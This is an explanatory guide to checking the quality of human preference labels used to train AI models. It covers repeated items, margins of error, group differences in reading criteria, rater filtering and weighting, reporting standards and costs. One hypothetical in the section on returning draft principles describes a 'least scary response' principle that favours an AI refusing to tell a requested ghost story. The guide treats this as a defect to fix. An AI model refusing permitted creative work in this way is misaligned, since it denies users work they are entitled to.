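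A pilot then shows whether the task works in practice. *The Shape of Power* (2026), a project on labelling dialogues, used lessons from a first pilot to shorten its guidelines and add worked examples before a second. Designing the labels and piloting them took seven months in total.

High agreement in a pilot may not last. In *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026), three raters with backgrounds in psychology practised on 50 dialogues until their kappa reached 0.75. In the main evaluation it averaged 0.61. Some drop is likely whenever a group practises until it reaches a target, because the score that met the target may have been high partly by chance. Agreement on a fresh batch of items better predicts agreement in the main evaluation.

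### Repeated, reworded and reordered items

For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and preferably in a later session. The repeat should show the same responses together, because otherwise a changed answer may only reflect what else was on the screen.

Reworded items are harder to write because the new wording must keep the old meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues rightly reject "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" as a pair, since the second adds a criterion. They accept a pair that asks how harmful a prompt is and how dangerous it is, which is doubtful because many people would call a racist joke harmful but not dangerous. They also budget two to four hours of skilled work for 1,000 pairs, or 7 to 14 seconds per pair, which is too little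 time to check that the meanings match.

The exact repeats provide a baseline for the other checks. If raters change 20% of their answers when nothing has changed, they will probably change about 20% on reworded items even if the wording has no effect. Only the excess over that baseline suggests that the wording affected their answers. With 200 items of each kind and change rates of 20% and 30%, the 10-point excess has a margin of error of about 8 points. The same comparison works for pairs shown in the opposite order, as long as the team doesn't change the order and the wording at once.

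Raters also need a way to say that they have no preference. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "I can't judge" would distinguish two answers that a single tie option combines. Ghafouri and colleagues advise against penalising raters for using such options, and suggest tracking how often they do. If raters can't judge 30% of the medical questions, the team needs raters with medical training more than extra labels.

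### How many repeats are enough

Suppose raters answer 200 repeated items and change their answer on 20% of them. If the items are independent, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 200) ≈ 0.055

so the true rate probably lies between 14.5 and 25.5%. Halving the margin would take four times as many items.

The items aren't independent if the same person answers several of them. A careless rater will fail many and a careful one few, so ten answers from one person reveal less about raters in general than one answer from each of ten people. Survey statisticians allow for this by multiplying the margin by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of repeats per rater and ρ is how strongly one person's failures go together, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ at 0.2, the same 200 repeats give very different margins:

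| Raters | Repeats each | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 5.5 points |
| 40 | 5 | 7.4 points |
| 10 | 20 | 12.1 points |

Hitzig and colleagues dealt with this problem in CoVal by grouping each rater's answers when they calculated their margins of error.

Spreading the repeats over many raters gives the best estimate for the dataset, but leaves too few per rater to grade individuals. Suppose each rater gets five repeats and the team drops anyone who fails two or more. A rater whose true failure rate is 20% has no failures 32.8% of the time and one failure 41.0% of the time, so the rule drops about 26% of such raters. Raters who guess on every item fail half the repeats on average, and the rule keeps 19% of them.

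If 100 of 1,000 raters guess, the rule drops about 81 of them and 236 of the other 900, so about three quarters of the people it removes weren't guessing.

Twenty repeats per rater work much better, because dropping anyone who fails seven or more removes about 9% of ordinary raters and 94% of guessers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. If 5% of items are repeats, each rater must judge 300 to 400 items, so 10,000 comparisons would come from only 25 to 33 people. A team that wants 250 raters should use its repeats to evaluate the questions and not grade individual raters, except those who fail on obvious items.

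### Whether groups read a criterion alike

These repeats will not reveal when one group consistently interprets a word differently from other groups. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) reviews the statistical methods for detecting this problem. The methods compare answers from people in different groups who are at the same level on whatever the question measures.

With raters, the level belongs to the response they are judging. Suppose two groups score the same 300 responses. They agree on overall quality, placing the same 100 responses in each of three levels, but differ when asked whether each response is helpful:

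| Overall quality, according to both groups | Group 1 answers "helpful" | Group 2 answers "helpful" |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 16% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% |
| High | 90% | 80% |
| All responses | 60% | 45% |

The two groups think equally well of the responses, though a developer who saw only the last row might conclude that the assistant serves group 2 badly. At every quality level, the odds that group 1 calls a response helpful are 2.25 times those for group 2. For medium responses, the odds are 60 to 40 in group 1 and 40 to 60 in group 2. If group 2 had liked the responses less, it would also have given them lower marks for quality, and the gap would have shrunk or disappeared once the developer compared responses with equal marks.

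The Mantel–Haenszel test, a standard method, combines the odds ratios from each level into one estimate. Logistic regression can also detect a gap that widens or narrows as quality rises. Neither method can explain the gap, so the team has to return to interviews. Small samples will also hide the gap. The margin of error on the 20-point gap at the medium level is about 14 points with 100 independent judgements per group, but about 25 points with 30.

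The comparison uses overall quality as its anchor, so it relies on both groups meaning the same thing by that term. In an example from Wallin and Huang, two groups answer five questions, and the true differences between the groups in how the questions work are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 in log-odds. An analyst who wrongly uses the fifth question as the anchor will find differences of −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0. These results fit the answers as well as the true values do, but they make the three sound questions look faulty and the worst one look sound, and one group seems to score 0.8 higher on the trait itself.

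One remedy is to assume that the groups read most questions the same way, and to compare the difference between groups on each question with the median difference, which is zero in this example. This fails if the groups read most of the questions differently. A team should therefore ask several narrow questions, such as ones about accuracy and clarity, and use the interviews to decide which ones everyone reads the same way.

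A related method separates strict raters from bad responses when people have judged different items. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to a hate speech dataset with ten questions per comment. They model each choice between neighbouring options on a scale as

log-odds of the more hateful option = comment − question − rater − step

The terms are how hateful the comment is, how hateful a comment must be to get a yes to the question, how reluctant the rater is to call anything hateful, and the threshold for that step on the scale. The threshold should rise with each step.

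Nine language models' ratings of the comments agreed well on a question about violence, with an alpha of 0.758. Yet the steps on that question were out of order, so a higher option didn't reliably mean a more hateful comment. The people who built the dataset had found a similar fault in human answers to a question about genocide, and cut that question's options from five to two.

### Returning draft principles with cases

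People who vote on a principle usually don't see what it does. A team can fix this by returning the draft principles to participants with cases that those principles would decide. To find such cases, the team runs the AI labeller on many pairs of responses, with and without the principle, and keeps the pairs where the labeller's choice changes.

Participants should first choose between two responses without seeing the principle, so that it can't steer them. The team then shows them the principle and the response it favours, and asks whether to keep, reword or drop the principle. For example, one principle in Anthropic's public constitution favours the least scary response. Suppose 88% of participants endorse this principle, and 85% choose the calmer response when a user is waiting for test results, but only 30% choose the less scary response, a refusal, when a user asks for a ghost story.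 The team could narrow the principle to users who haven't asked to be frightened, then test the new wording on fresh cases.

A team that chooses all the cases itself can make a principle look good by picking easy ones. It would help to let people who voted against the principle propose some of the cases. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest checking whether people endorse "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" equally often. They call the two statements logically equivalent, though an assistant that withholds bad news without lying arguably violates only the first.

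If 100 people judge a case, the margin of error is at most 10 percentage points. At that sample size, twenty principles with two cases each would need 4,000 judgements, or 20 from each of 200 people.

About two thirds of the original participants in the CoVal study came back, but the study asked them only to rank new responses, not to approve the finished rubrics. A team should also recruit some new people, as Hitzig and colleagues did, because participants who felt ignored the first time may be less likely to return.

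### What to do after a failed check

Ghafouri and colleagues choose a remedy based on the kind of failure. The kinds are hard to tell apart in practice, so it is safer to start with the remedy that loses the least.

| Remedy | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the question | Many people fail on the same items, or groups read a word differently | Old and new labels measure different things |
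| Collect more labels | Answers vary at random and the estimate is too rough | Any shared bias remains |
| Give less weight | Some raters are much less consistent than others | Raters with few labels get unreliable weights |
| Exclude | A rater fails on obvious items or clicks through | Legitimate views disappear with the careless answers |

Excluding people who fail a check can change whose views count, even when the check looks neutral. Suppose 200 people compare two responses. Of 140 native English speakers, 40% prefer response A, and of 60 people who speak English as a second language, 80% do. A wins with 52% of the votes. A repeat check then removes 10% of the native speakers and half of the second-language speakers, who were removed because the question's wording confused them. If the people removed from each group have the same preferences as those who remain, A's share falls to 48%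 and B wins. Rewriting the question in plainer English could have kept everyone.

Filters based on agreement are riskier still, because they remove people for disagreeing. *CIG* (2026), a study of how much each remark adds to a discussion, recruited 88 raters and dropped 10 for consistently low agreement with their peers. When two raters agreed poorly, the study hired a third and removed the outlier. The outlier may have been careless, but could also have been the only rater who read closely.

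*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes to infer how attentive chatbot users are from how often they prefer the stronger of two models, and to keep only the attentive users' labels. A careful reader who prefers the weaker model's shorter responses would look inattentive. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a dataset for training reward models, discarded 15% of its samples because the raters, a small group of PhD students, couldn't agree on them. The remaining data therefore covers only the cases on which those few students agreed.

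### Whether filtering or weighting helps

Ghafouri and colleagues haven't tested whether acting on their checks improves a reward model. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that clean labels in other ways and evaluate the trained assistant instead of the reward model.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) jointly estimates how reliable each rater is and which response in each pair is better. The method starts with a guess at the better responses, calculates how often each rater picks them, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the results settle. Training then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree and leaves out pairs estimated to be ties.

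They trained two small models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using three methods that learn directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Weighting raised the score in 32 of 36 comparisons with ordinary training. Most of these gains were modest, and 15 were statistically significant. With the most common method and MultiPref's labels, the Llama model's win rate against an older GPT-4 on hard questions rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Removing the pairs that raters said they were least confident about raised it to 45.2%, so about half of that gain did not require modelling the raters.

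The HelpSteer2 results need more caution. The dataset doesn't identify raters, so the researchers treated each label's position in the file as if it were a person. With the same method as before, the weighted Llama model scored 36.7% on the hard questions. That was higher than the 35.0% from ordinary training, but lower than the 36.9% the model scored before any of this training.

A low reliability score didn't always mean the rater was bad. On MultiPref, the lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs. The method also assumes one underlying preference per pair, so a careful rater who often sides with the minority tends to look unreliable.

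In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, one of which was labeled by a model. They trained Llama-3-8B on each cleaned dataset and scored its responses with a separate reward model. The only method that beat no cleaning on all four datasets removes a pair when most of six public reward models score the other response above the recorded choice. Reversing the labels on those pairs instead of removing the pairs did worse than no cleaning on three of the four datasets.

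| Dataset | Average score, no cleaning | Disputed pairs removed | Disputed labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removal looks safer than reversal. But reward models did the filtering and another reward model did the scoring, so some of the gain may come from biases they share. GPT-4o also compared the responses and generally favored those from models trained after removal, though it may share those biases too. This kind of cleaning also makes new labels agree more with existing reward models, which defeats the purpose if the team collected the labels to find where those models are wrong.

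A team could test its own filter fairly cheaply by training one reward model on the filtered labels and another on a random subset of the same size, then comparing them on pairs that neither had seen. The test labels should come from careful raters in every group, including the groups from which the filter removed the most people. The random subset lets the team separate the effect of the filter from the effect of having less data.

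### What to publish

Outsiders often can't check how human feedback was collected, because researchers don't report it. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people had evaluated long texts written by language models. About half described the guidelines, 46% reported how well the raters agreed, 29% mentioned pay and 6% reported filtering their data. None used a power analysis, which calculates how many judgements a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. The papers most often used three raters, and the median sample was 170 items.

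Mei and colleagues gave credit for even a brief mention of a topic, so the real gaps are probably larger. Studies with one rater have no inter-rater agreement to report, but only 51% of the papers with several raters reported it. An older survey in *LongEval* (2023) covered 44 papers on summarising long texts, of which 12 reported agreement and two released their raw ratings.

Mei and colleagues also offer a sample paragraph, based on their own study, that covers the essentials in a few lines. The paragraph gives their agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, but their methods section gives it as 81%. Errors like this are easy to make, which is a good reason to publish the labels so that others can recalculate the figure.

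For a preference dataset, a useful release would include:

- the construct, the full instructions and pictures of the screen
- how the team recruited raters, what it paid them and which groups they came from
- every individual label, with a code for the rater, the time, the wording and the order of the responses
- the results of the repeats, and agreement before and after any filtering
- everything the team removed, with the reason.

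The rater codes matter most, because without them nobody else can check consistency or estimate reliability. They also pose some privacy risk, so the team may need to publish ages and locations only in broad bands. CoVal is a good precedent for the last item, because OpenAI published CoVal-full alongside CoVal-core and acknowledges that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among participants.

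### What the checks cost

Repeating 5% of 10,000 labels, at 50 cents each, adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Ghafouri and colleagues give this example in response to the usual objection that these checks cost too much, but it covers only the cost of the repeats.

A fuller estimate can start from the £10.60 an hour that the *CIG* researchers paid raters on Prolific. At two minutes per comparison, close to the lawyers' median in JudgmentBench, the plan would cost:

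| Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 comparisons | 333 | £3,533 |
| 500 exact repeats | 17 | £177 |
| 500 reworded or reordered repeats | 17 | £177 |
| Ten one-hour interviews | 10 | £106 |
| A pilot with 20 people for 40 minutes | 13 | £141 |
| Returning 20 principles to 200 people for 40 minutes | 133 | £1,413 |

The checks add about £600, or 17%, to the cost of the labels. Returning the principles costs more than twice as much as those checks, although a team could begin with the few principles that decide the most cases. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) reports a rate of £22.59 an hour for professional annotators. At that rate, the labels would cost £7,530 and their checks £1,280, which is still 17%.

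These figures leave out the platform's fees and the researchers' time. Writing the reworded items, interviewing raters and analysing the results could easily take one person several weeks, which would cost more than all the raters in a project this small. For a large developer with a $500,000 contract of the kind Lambert describes, repeating 5% of the labels would add about $25,000, while ten interviews would cost no more than they do here.
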